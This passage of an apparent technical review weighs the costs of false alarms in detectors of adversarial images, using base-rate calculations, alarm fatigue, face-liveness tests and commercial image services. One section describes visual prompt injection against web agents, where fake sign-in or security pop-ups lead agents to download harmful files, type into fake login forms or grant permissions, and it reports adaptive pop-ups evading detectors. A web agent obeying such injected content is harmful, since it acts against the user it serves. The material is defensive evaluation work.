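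$$(1-p)\,f\,C_F + p\,(1-d)\,C_M.$$

Without a detector, the expected cost is $p\,C_M$. The detector therefore pays only if

$$\frac{C_M}{C_F} > \frac{(1-p)f}{pd}.$$

In the invented service with a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector saves money only if a missed attack costs more than about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 10 cents in staff time, a missed attack has to cost more than $100 on average, or more than $1,400 at a false-alarm rate of 14%. This calculation assumes that flagging an attack prevents all of its damage and that handling a genuine alarm costs nothing. If flagging prevents only half of the damage, the break-even ratio at the 1% rate doubles to about 2,000.

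The costs also determine the best threshold. Loosening it slightly raises the false-alarm rate by $\Delta f$ and the detection rate by $\Delta d$, which is worthwhile if

$$\frac{\Delta d}{\Delta f} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

*A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) expresses this rule as a slope on the ROC curve. If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the slope for the image service is about 100. An additional 100 false alarms a day are then justified only if they raise the detection rate by at least one percentage point, or one more attack caught every ten days. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that operators should be able to change the threshold when the stakes change.

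The next table compares the detector above with a hypothetical one that catches only 60% of attacks but has a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Costs are per day, with one false alarm counted as one unit.

| Cost of a missed attack | No detector | 99.7% detection, 1% false alarms | 60% detection, 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,003 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,030 | 4,100 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,300 | 40,100 |

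The detector that misses four attacks in ten is cheaper until a missed attack costs about 2,500 times as much as a false alarm.

Ulvila and Gaffney worked through a similar case with data from a test of network detectors, in which 43 of 660,000 sessions were intrusions. They assumed that a missed intrusion cost 500 times as much as a false alarm. One detector did best at a false-alarm rate of 0.015%, where it caught 72% of intrusions. This reduced the expected cost per session from 0.033 to 0.009 times the cost of a false alarm. If fewer than about one session in 15 million were an intrusion, ignoring every alarm would minimize the expected cost. If more than 0.71% were, treating every session as an intrusion would minimize it.

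### A base rate that reacts to the defence

These calculations need a base rate, which nobody knows for a real service because missed attacks usually leave no record. It can also change in response to the detector. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, model attacker and defender as players in a game. An attack is worth attempting if its chance of success exceeds

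$$\mu = \frac{O + R_-}{R_+ + R_-},$$

where $O$ is the cost of an attempt, $R_+$ the reward for success and $R_-$ the penalty for failure. If success is worth 100, an attempt costs 1 and failure carries no penalty, the attacker needs a success rate above 1%. A detector that stops 99.7% of attacks would deter this attacker, but one that stops 98% would not. Samsinger and colleagues expect $\mu$ to be close to zero in practice, since attempts are cheap and attackers are rarely punished, so few detectors would deter anyone.

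If all errors are equally bad, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier was a better choice than an ordinary one in one comparison only when more than about 17% of images were adversarial. On the same assumption, a detector that catches 99.7% of adversarial images and falsely flags 1% of clean ones is worth using when more than about 1% of images are adversarial.

A detector can look worse when it deters attackers. If the image service's detector deterred nine of the ten daily attacks, only one alarm in 10,000 would be genuine. An operator might conclude that the detector was useless and remove it, and the attacks could then return.

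Cárdenas and colleagues suggest planning for a range of base rates instead of a single estimate. They also allow for attackers who lower the detection rate or provoke false alarms, and they choose the detector and threshold with the lowest worst-case cost. The worst case usually lies at the upper end of that range.

An average base rate also combines background attacks, such as someone trying a published method on many services, with targeted attacks by people who have studied this service. Suppose that nine of the ten daily attacks are background attacks that would each do as much harm as 100 false alarms, and that the detector catches all nine. The tenth attacker knows the detector, evades it and does as much harm as 10,000 false alarms. The detector has caught 90% of the attacks, but it has prevented only as much harm as 900 false alarms would do, while raising about 10,000 of them.

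However, a targeted attacker may need several attempts, which can help the defender. *Feature Squeezing* notes that flagging failed adversarial examples helps detect attacks early. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest user who sends 20 images has only about a 0.1% chance of three or more alarms, so several alarms from one account are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single one. This assumes that false alarms are independent, which is unrealistic if all 20 images come from the same faulty camera. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts.

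### What can follow an alarm

The cost of a false alarm depends largely on what the system does next.

| Response | Effect on a clean image | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | The user gets no label | Some users may be refused repeatedly |
| Ask a person to review it | The answer is delayed | Staff can review only a limited number |
| Run a slower detector | The answer is slightly delayed | Both detectors may make the same mistake |
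| Request another image | The user has to take a new picture | An attacker can alter the new image too |
| Correct the label | The label may change from right to wrong | The correction may be unreliable |

Human review is worthwhile only if it costs less than both refusing the image and letting it pass. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) gives a condition of this kind for handing cases to a person. For the image service, where about 0.1% of flagged images are adversarial, a review must cost less than $0.999\,C_F$ and less than $0.001\,C_M$, where $C_F$ is now the cost of refusing a clean image. If a missed attack costs 500 times as much as refusing a clean image, a review must cost less than half of $C_F$.

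Requesting another image works best when the attacker can alter a file but not the scene or the camera, because a new photograph won't contain the alteration. It is less useful for clean images taken in fog or with a grainy camera, because the second picture will probably set off the same false alarm.

A self-driving car has to respond immediately, but a service that screens uploaded pictures can often wait for more evidence. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) compared responses to simulated sensor alarms under 144 combinations of costs and attack rates. Waiting six hours was cheapest in 113 of them, but the model didn't include a cost for the delay. Deciding immediately is better if each hour of an ongoing attack does more damage than roughly 0.4% to 0.8% of the cost of missing the attack. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for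 IT Security Breaches* also proposes waiting-time policies, since acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

False alarms do little harm if the system automatically corrects the label and the correction is accurate. *Performance and Resilience of Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (2019) found this in control systems that adjust for suspected attacks. With perfect correction, false alarms did no harm at any threshold, but with inaccurate correction the operator had to choose a high threshold. In the image service, Wang and colleagues' method of excluding the predicted label would correct about eight of the ten attacks each day but mislabel nearly all of the 10,000 falsely flagged images, assuming that the classifier had labelled most of them correctly.

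### Two detectors in sequence

A second detector that checks only flagged images can remove most false alarms. Suppose the image service adds one with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| | Clean images | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Received per day | 999,990 | 10 |
| Flagged by the first detector | 10,000 | 9.97 |
| Also flagged by the second | 100 | 9.47 |

About one final alarm in 12 is now genuine, instead of one in 1,000. The break-even cost ratio falls from about 1,000 to 11, not counting the cost of running the second detector. Someone who reviews 12 alarms an hour would need about nine hours a day to review the final alarms.

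The second detector can be slow because it checks only about 1% of the images. EPS-AD, which takes 2.4 seconds per ImageNet image, would need less than seven hours a day on one graphics card to check those. Checking all million images would take about 28 days.

The example assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, so the second flags 1% of the clean images that the first one flagged, the same rate as for clean images in general. If both react to grain, the second might flag 30% of them instead. There would then be 3,000 false alarms a day, and only about one in 320 final alarms would be genuine. The example also assumes that the second detector catches 95% of the attacks that the first one caught. Developers should therefore measure the second detector's error rates on images that the first one has flagged.

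The best rule for combining two detectors depends partly on how rare attacks are. Ulvila and Gaffney analysed two independent detectors with identical performance and a cost ratio of 500. When fewer than about one session in 400,000 was an intrusion, responding only if both detectors raised an alarm had the lowest expected cost. Above that rate, responding if either raised an alarm was the better rule. At the base rate in the network test, responding to either reduced the expected cost to less than a third of a single detector's. False alarms were already so rare there that missed intrusions accounted for most of the cost.

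### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms may stop responding properly to real ones, which is called alarm fatigue. Axelsson had no experiments on this from computer security, so he drew on studies of industrial plants. He concluded that most operators would stop trusting a system well before half of its alarms were false. *Cry Wolf* (2020) cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common.

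Hospitals provide some of the best-documented examples. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care units produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and earlier studies found that over 80% require no clinical action. Not all of these are false alarms, since a device may correctly report a change that needs no treatment. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses silenced, ignored, switched off or responded late to 61% of alarms, and still did so for 53% after receiving a manual on managing them.

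*AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* reports higher fatigue scores among nurses with more alarms that needed no action. The average score was 27.6 where these made up less than 30% of alarms and 35.4 where they made up more than 70%. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show that the alarms caused the fatigue.

Ndichu and colleagues describe security analysts who cope with too many alarms by suppressing whole categories of alerts or looking only at those marked as severe, which creates blind spots for attackers to exploit. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that rules for suppressing false alarms accumulate and persist. Plevris (2024) warns in *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* that frequent false alarms in image-based inspection of bridges and buildings could lead engineers to distrust the system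 and add manual checks, which would defeat the purpose of automation.

Reviewer fatigue reduces the share of attacks the system stops. If tired reviewers dismiss half of the genuine alarms in the image service, the system stops only about five of the ten daily attacks, even though the detector flags nearly all of them.

### False alarms that attackers provoke

An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the term "false positive attack" for an input that makes a system detect something that isn't there, such as harmless software that a malware detector flags. Cárdenas and colleagues describe the same threat in networks, where an intruder sends traffic that triggers alarms but looks harmless to the operator.

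Provoking false alarms is probably easier than evading a detector, because the image doesn't need to fool the classifier and its alterations can be visible. The attacker may want to exhaust the reviewers, hide a real attack among the false alarms, or push the operator into making the detector less sensitive, so that it misses more attacks. *RADAMS* (2021) calls this an informational denial-of-service attack and proposes a way to manage alerts and operators' attention during one. If the system refuses flagged images, an attacker who can alter other people's images could also deny those people service.

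Cárdenas and colleagues include these attacks in their cost model. If an attacker can make a share $\alpha$ of otherwise harmless inputs trigger alarms, the false-alarm rate rises to

$$f' = \alpha + (1-\alpha)f.$$

In the image service, an $\alpha$ of 1% would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.99%. An attacker who controlled about 10,000 of the million daily images could double the number of false alarms and the break-even cost ratio. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the same 10,000 images would multiply the number of false alarms by about 1,000, so a detector with very few natural false alarms needs protection against deliberate ones.

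Limiting how many flagged images from one account can reach human reviewers makes it harder to flood them with false alarms, although an attacker can open more accounts. Automatic responses, such as a second detector or a request for another image, also help because they don't use up reviewers' time. But if the attacker can also fool the second detector, the false alarms still reach the reviewers.

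## Rejecting inputs in working vision systems

Most of the results above come from small image sets. Evidence from working systems is harder to find, and little of it concerns generative models. Official tests cover commercial face-recognition products, and researchers have tested detectors on live commercial image services. For newer systems, such as vision-language models and web agents, the results below come from laboratories. None of these tests measures how often a generative detector rejects honest users' images in everyday use.

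### Presentation attacks on face recognition

Many banks and government services let people prove their identity with a selfie. An attacker can hold a printed photo up to the camera, play a video on a tablet or wear a silicone mask. The component that looks for these presentation attacks is called a presentation-attack detector, or liveness detector. Passive detectors examine only the picture or video, while active ones also ask the user to do something, such as blink.

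These attacks are physical. They change what is in front of the camera, whereas an adversarial example usually changes the pixel values of a file. But the detector makes the same kind of decision, and the test results show what happens when ordinary people have to pass it. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates:

$$\mathrm{APCER} = \frac{\text{attacks accepted as genuine}}{\text{all attacks}}, \qquad \mathrm{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine attempts rejected as attacks}}{\text{all genuine attempts}}.$$

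The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is one minus the detection rate. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the false-alarm rate.

The largest public comparison is NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), which tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 21,000 genuine images and 20,000 attacks. NIST disclosed only the attack types that several developers could detect well. The table gives the best result on still images for each type of impersonation attack.

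| Attack | Attacks accepted, with 1% of genuine users rejected | Genuine users rejected, with 1% of attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| Same, zoomed in to hide the edges | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 13% | 20.0% |

No single product performs as well as the table suggests, because different algorithms came first on different attacks. The results in the last column also depend on a separate threshold for each attack type, chosen with the attack scores already known. A real system needs one threshold for all attack types. If that threshold had to stop 99% of type 4 attacks, even the best algorithm would reject one genuine user in five. The 0% for silicone masks comes from only 207 images, so by the Rule of 3 the true rate could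 be as high as 1.4%.

Detection was generally worse when the attacker only wanted to avoid being recognised, for example to get past a watchlist. The best algorithm missed 62% of type 4 attacks of this kind when it rejected 1% of genuine users.

NIST scored only what each algorithm reported, regardless of its method, so the results do not measure generative models in particular. Many entries were probably supervised detectors. NIST kept attack types secret partly to discourage developers from tuning their algorithms to specific attacks.

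Adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack. Ngan and colleagues also compared demographic groups, using a threshold that rejected about 3% of white men. Rejection rates for other groups varied by algorithm, and no group was consistently worse off.

The NIST test left out injection attacks, in which software feeds a digital image directly into the system in place of the camera's picture. An attacker with an imperceptibly altered image would probably need to inject it, because printing and rephotographing it could destroy the alteration. A good score in the test is therefore no evidence of protection against adversarial examples.

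### Tests with volunteers and phones

NIST used archived pictures of cooperative people in front of a fixed camera, while the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run tests closer to everyday conditions. In an earlier round, 661 volunteers took selfies on phones, and the target was to reject no more than 1% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. On attacks with screens and printouts, the median error rate was 2%, but one system's was 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Error rates also varied significantly with the model of phone, for both genuine users and attackers, so a product's false-alarm rate on one phone may not hold on another.

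Results of a newer DHS test appeared in March 2026. According to Paravision, one of the vendors, the test covered six active and twelve passive systems, with attacks ranging from printouts and screen replays to masks and more expensive methods. Systems could reject at most 5% of genuine users. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the twelve passive systems met this limit, but only one met the requirement on attacks.

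Only two of the 18 systems met every requirement. Paravision's passive system rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and accepted 1.7% of attacks, in 2.3 seconds. Idemia's active system rejected 4.8% of genuine users and accepted 3.3% of attacks, and its average transaction took 23 seconds. Another active system accepted no attacks but narrowly failed because it rejected about 6% of genuine users.

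Rejection rates of this size may be tolerable because a person can usually try again. Suppose Idemia's figures apply to each attempt and attempts are independent. With two attempts, the share of genuine users rejected falls from 4.8% to

$$0.048^2 \approx 0.2\%,$$

but an attacker also gets a second chance, so the share of attackers accepted rises from 3.3% to

$$1 - (1 - 0.033)^2 \approx 6.5\%.$$

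The benefit to genuine users is probably smaller than this. Someone whose phone caused the first rejection will use the same phone again.

The same error rates would have different consequences in driving. A car that processes 30 images a second with a 1% false-alarm rate would reject an image roughly every three seconds, and it can't stop to retake them. It could ignore isolated alarms and respond only to several in a row, but in fog or glare many consecutive images might trigger alarms. Braking unnecessarily can cause an accident, so the car would need some other safe response, such as relying on different sensors. A content-moderation service can at least hold back a flagged upload for review. Selfie checks are therefore a poor guide to what false-alarm rate would be acceptable in driving or content moderation.

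### Adversarial images on six commercial services

The closest thing to a field test of a detector for adversarial examples comes from *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* (February 2026), in which Shen, Bi and colleagues tested their detector, Falcon, on the image-recognition services of Baidu, Tencent, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google. The services had not adopted Falcon. Customers of such services see only labels and confidence scores, so they cannot use a detector that needs access to the classifier's inner layers.

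Falcon adds noise to an image, submits both versions and compares the answers. Like one of USAD's statistics, it relies on adversarial examples lying close to a class boundary, where a little noise often changes the label again. Ordinary random noise also upsets the labels of many clean images. Falcon therefore uses an autoencoder, trained only on clean images, to decide where the noise should go. The noise pattern $n$ is the difference between the image and its reconstruction, which lies mostly in edges and fine texture. Falcon multiplies this pattern by a strength $\sigma$, which a second network learns to choose by minimising

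$$\frac{1}{\sigma} + 0.1\,\lVert \sigma n \rVert_2.$$

As the noise gets stronger, the first term falls and the second rises. For a given pattern, the minimum is at $\sigma = \sqrt{10/\lVert n \rVert_2}$, so the added noise has a total size of $\sqrt{10\,\lVert n \rVert_2}$. Images that the autoencoder reproduces badly therefore get more noise, which could make false alarms more common on very detailed photographs.

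If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the service's confidence scores before and after the noise, the detection statistic is

$$\mathbb{1}\{\text{label changed}\} + 1 - \cos(y_1, y_2),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the scores keep the same proportions. Falcon is mainly a useful non-generative comparison, because it judges an image by how stable its label is and not by how well it fits a model of clean images. But it does depend on a reconstruction model to shape the noise.

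The table compares the detector with three others that need only the service's answers. The ranges cover all six services and four attacks, none of which was designed to evade the detector. The times are for Baidu's service.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Queries per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 78–96% | 5% | 2 | 1.6 s |
| Random noise | 59–76% | 11–15% | about 1,000 | 700 s |
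| MagNet | 7–60% | 5% | 2 | 1.4 s |
| Feature squeezing | 6–48% | 5% | 4 | 2.8 s |

Falcon clearly performed best, and MagNet, which relies on an autoencoder's reconstructions, did poorly. The false-alarm rates are much less certain than the ranking because they come from only 100 clean images. A 5% rate means five false alarms, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. Even a true rate of 5% would be far too high for a service that is rarely attacked.

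The experiment also showed a practical problem with class-conditional detectors. ContraNet reconstructs an image under the predicted label, so it can't work with labels that were missing from its training set. Commercial services use their own labels and do not publish their training images, so Shen and colleagues left ContraNet out of the test on live services. In a laboratory test on ImageNet with all 1,000 labels available, ContraNet caught 67% to 86% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 89% to 94% for Falcon.

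A detector that ignores the label can still catch fewer attacks when its training set covers few classes. For nine of the ten kinds of attack, MagNet caught 53% to 66% when it was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. When it was trained on only ten of the classes, it caught 31% to 35%. Falcon's detection rate fell much less, to between 80% and 85%.

With the ten-class training set, Falcon detected about 82% of ordinary PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, but about 52% of versions designed to evade it. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that Falcon maintains its accuracy against an attacker who knows everything about it. MagNet did far worse in a similar test, catching about 1% of attacks. All the tests with informed attackers used a ResNet-50 in the laboratory, so they do not show how well Falcon would work on a live service whose attackers had studied it.

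### A detector inside a vision-language model

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so they may have no predicted class to check. SAEgis, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, examines the model's inner layers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce a layer's output from a small number of active features, here at most 64 out of 32,768. The detector compares 800 clean images with 100 adversarial ones and selects the 256 features that respond more strongly to the adversarial images. For a new image, it counts how many of these features are active in each part of the image, averages the counts, and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

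SAEgis detects adversarial images by which of the autoencoder's features become active. It is partly supervised because finding the useful features required examples of attacks, although it sets its threshold on clean images alone. The researchers also tried the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a detection statistic, but it hardly differed between clean and adversarial images.

For its 2% false-alarm target, the paper reports precision (the share of alarms raised by adversarial images) and recall (the detection rate). Each test used 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, so precision and recall determine the number of false alarms. The table gives this number for the version that combines three layers, with ranges covering three attacks. The general images come from two collections of everyday pictures.

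| Images used to set up the detector | Images tested | Clean images flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Same collection | 0–2 of 100 | 99–100 of 100 |
| Medical | Same collection | 2–5 of 100 | 91–92 of 100 |
| General | Medical | 1–13 of 100 | 90–97 of 100 |
| Medical | General | 2–22 of 100 | 99–100 of 100 |

The false-alarm rate stayed fairly close to the target on familiar kinds of images. On unfamiliar ones, it was up to eleven times the target, while the detection rate stayed high. A developer who looked only at detected attacks would not notice the extra false alarms. The one-layer version was even less stable, and in the worst case it flagged about 41 of 100 clean medical images.

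One of the other detectors in the comparison compared the layers' full output with average clean and adversarial examples. After being set up on medical images, it flagged nearly every clean everyday image. Another, which used the model's attention to irrelevant questions, kept false alarms near 2% in the same test but caught only 28% to 48% of attacks.

### The cost of adapting a web-agent detector

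Web agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites, often by looking at screenshots. In visual prompt injection, an attacker can show the agent a pop-up that looks like an ordinary sign-in request or security check but leads to a malicious page. As with adversarial examples, a detector has difficulty telling the attack from legitimate images that closely resemble it, though the pop-up is plainly visible and so isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

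In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors with two agents on copies of ten websites. One agent worked from screenshots alone, and the other also received a list of the buttons and fields on the page. An attack succeeded if the agent requested a harmful file, typed into a fake login form or granted a permission before any alarm.

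WARD-2B, a detector that reads the screenshot, the page's code and the user's task, hardly helped at first. The researchers then trained it further on their own attack pages. To measure false alarms, they replaced the pop-ups' text with legitimate notices and removed the malicious links.

| | Screenshot agent, before | Screenshot agent, after | Agent with page elements, before | Agent with page elements, after |
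|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that compromised the agent | 91.5% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups | 1.1% | 38.9% | 1.1% | 76.7% |

The adapted detector had probably learned to respond to the style of these pop-ups more than to their malicious content. It also raised false alarms on 42% to 46% of harmless pop-ups from another collection, while the original detector raised none.

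These false-alarm rates are for pages with this kind of pop-up, not for ordinary browsing. If one page in ten showed such a pop-up and no other page set off an alarm, the overall rate would be 3.9% for one agent and 7.7% for the other. But an agent often has to get past a sign-in request or security check to do its task, so a false alarm on one can stop it from finishing.

The 0% also may not hold against attackers who adapt. It appears to refer to fixed attack pages, since the rates before training match those for attackers who did not adapt. In the same study, attackers who could revise a pop-up up to ten times in response to the defence were much more successful against some detectors. With SnapGuard, which looks for unusually simple screenshots and phrases that urge the user to act, compromise rates on the two agents rose from 16% and 24% to 81% and 78%. WARD-2B might therefore need retraining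 whenever attackers change their approach, and each round could add more false alarms.

Unlike detectors that look for malicious content, DeAction checks whether each action the agent proposes serves the user's task. On ordinary pages, with or without a cookie banner, it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs for the agent that received page elements and in 5 of 60 for the agent that received screenshots. The detectors that look for malicious content raised no false alarms. The same check can therefore be nearly unusable with one agent but tolerable with another, even on the same websites.

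### Autoencoder detectors in a public library

Developers can try a reconstruction-based detector without building one. Alibi Detect, an open-source software library, includes an autoencoder for detecting adversarial examples and correcting their labels. The library's guide, *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10*, shows how to download a trained version or train a new one. The detector's availability does not show that any company uses it to screen real images.

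The autoencoder differs from those in DARCCC and MagNet because its reconstructions need not look like the input. Training only requires the classifier $M$ to give the input $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$ similar class probabilities. The detection statistic is the disagreement that remains,

$$S(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x')\big).$$

An attack tuned to one exact image often stops working on the reconstruction, so the predictions for the two images differ. If $S$ is above the threshold, the system uses the label predicted for the reconstruction.

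In the guide's example, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduces a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 0%, and reconstructing every attacked image raises accuracy to 80%. The example then sets a threshold that flags 5% of clean images and tests the whole system on 1,600 clean images and 400 attacked ones. Accuracy rises from 73.8% to 82.1%, which is 165 more correct labels.

That improvement is smaller than you would expect from the 80% figure. If the system had corrected 80% of the 400 attacks without causing errors on clean images, it would have gained about 320 correct labels. At the chosen threshold, it should flag about 80 of the 1,600 clean images. Even if all of those went from a right label to a wrong one, the system can have corrected only about 245 attacks, or 61%. The detector therefore probably missed many attacks that the reconstruction could have corrected.

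The example also tests the detector under easier conditions than it would face in real use. One image in five is adversarial, and the clean images are among those used to set the threshold. Alibi Detect also suggests using the same statistic to find image corruptions that harm the classifier, although these detections would be false alarms if the goal were to find attacks.
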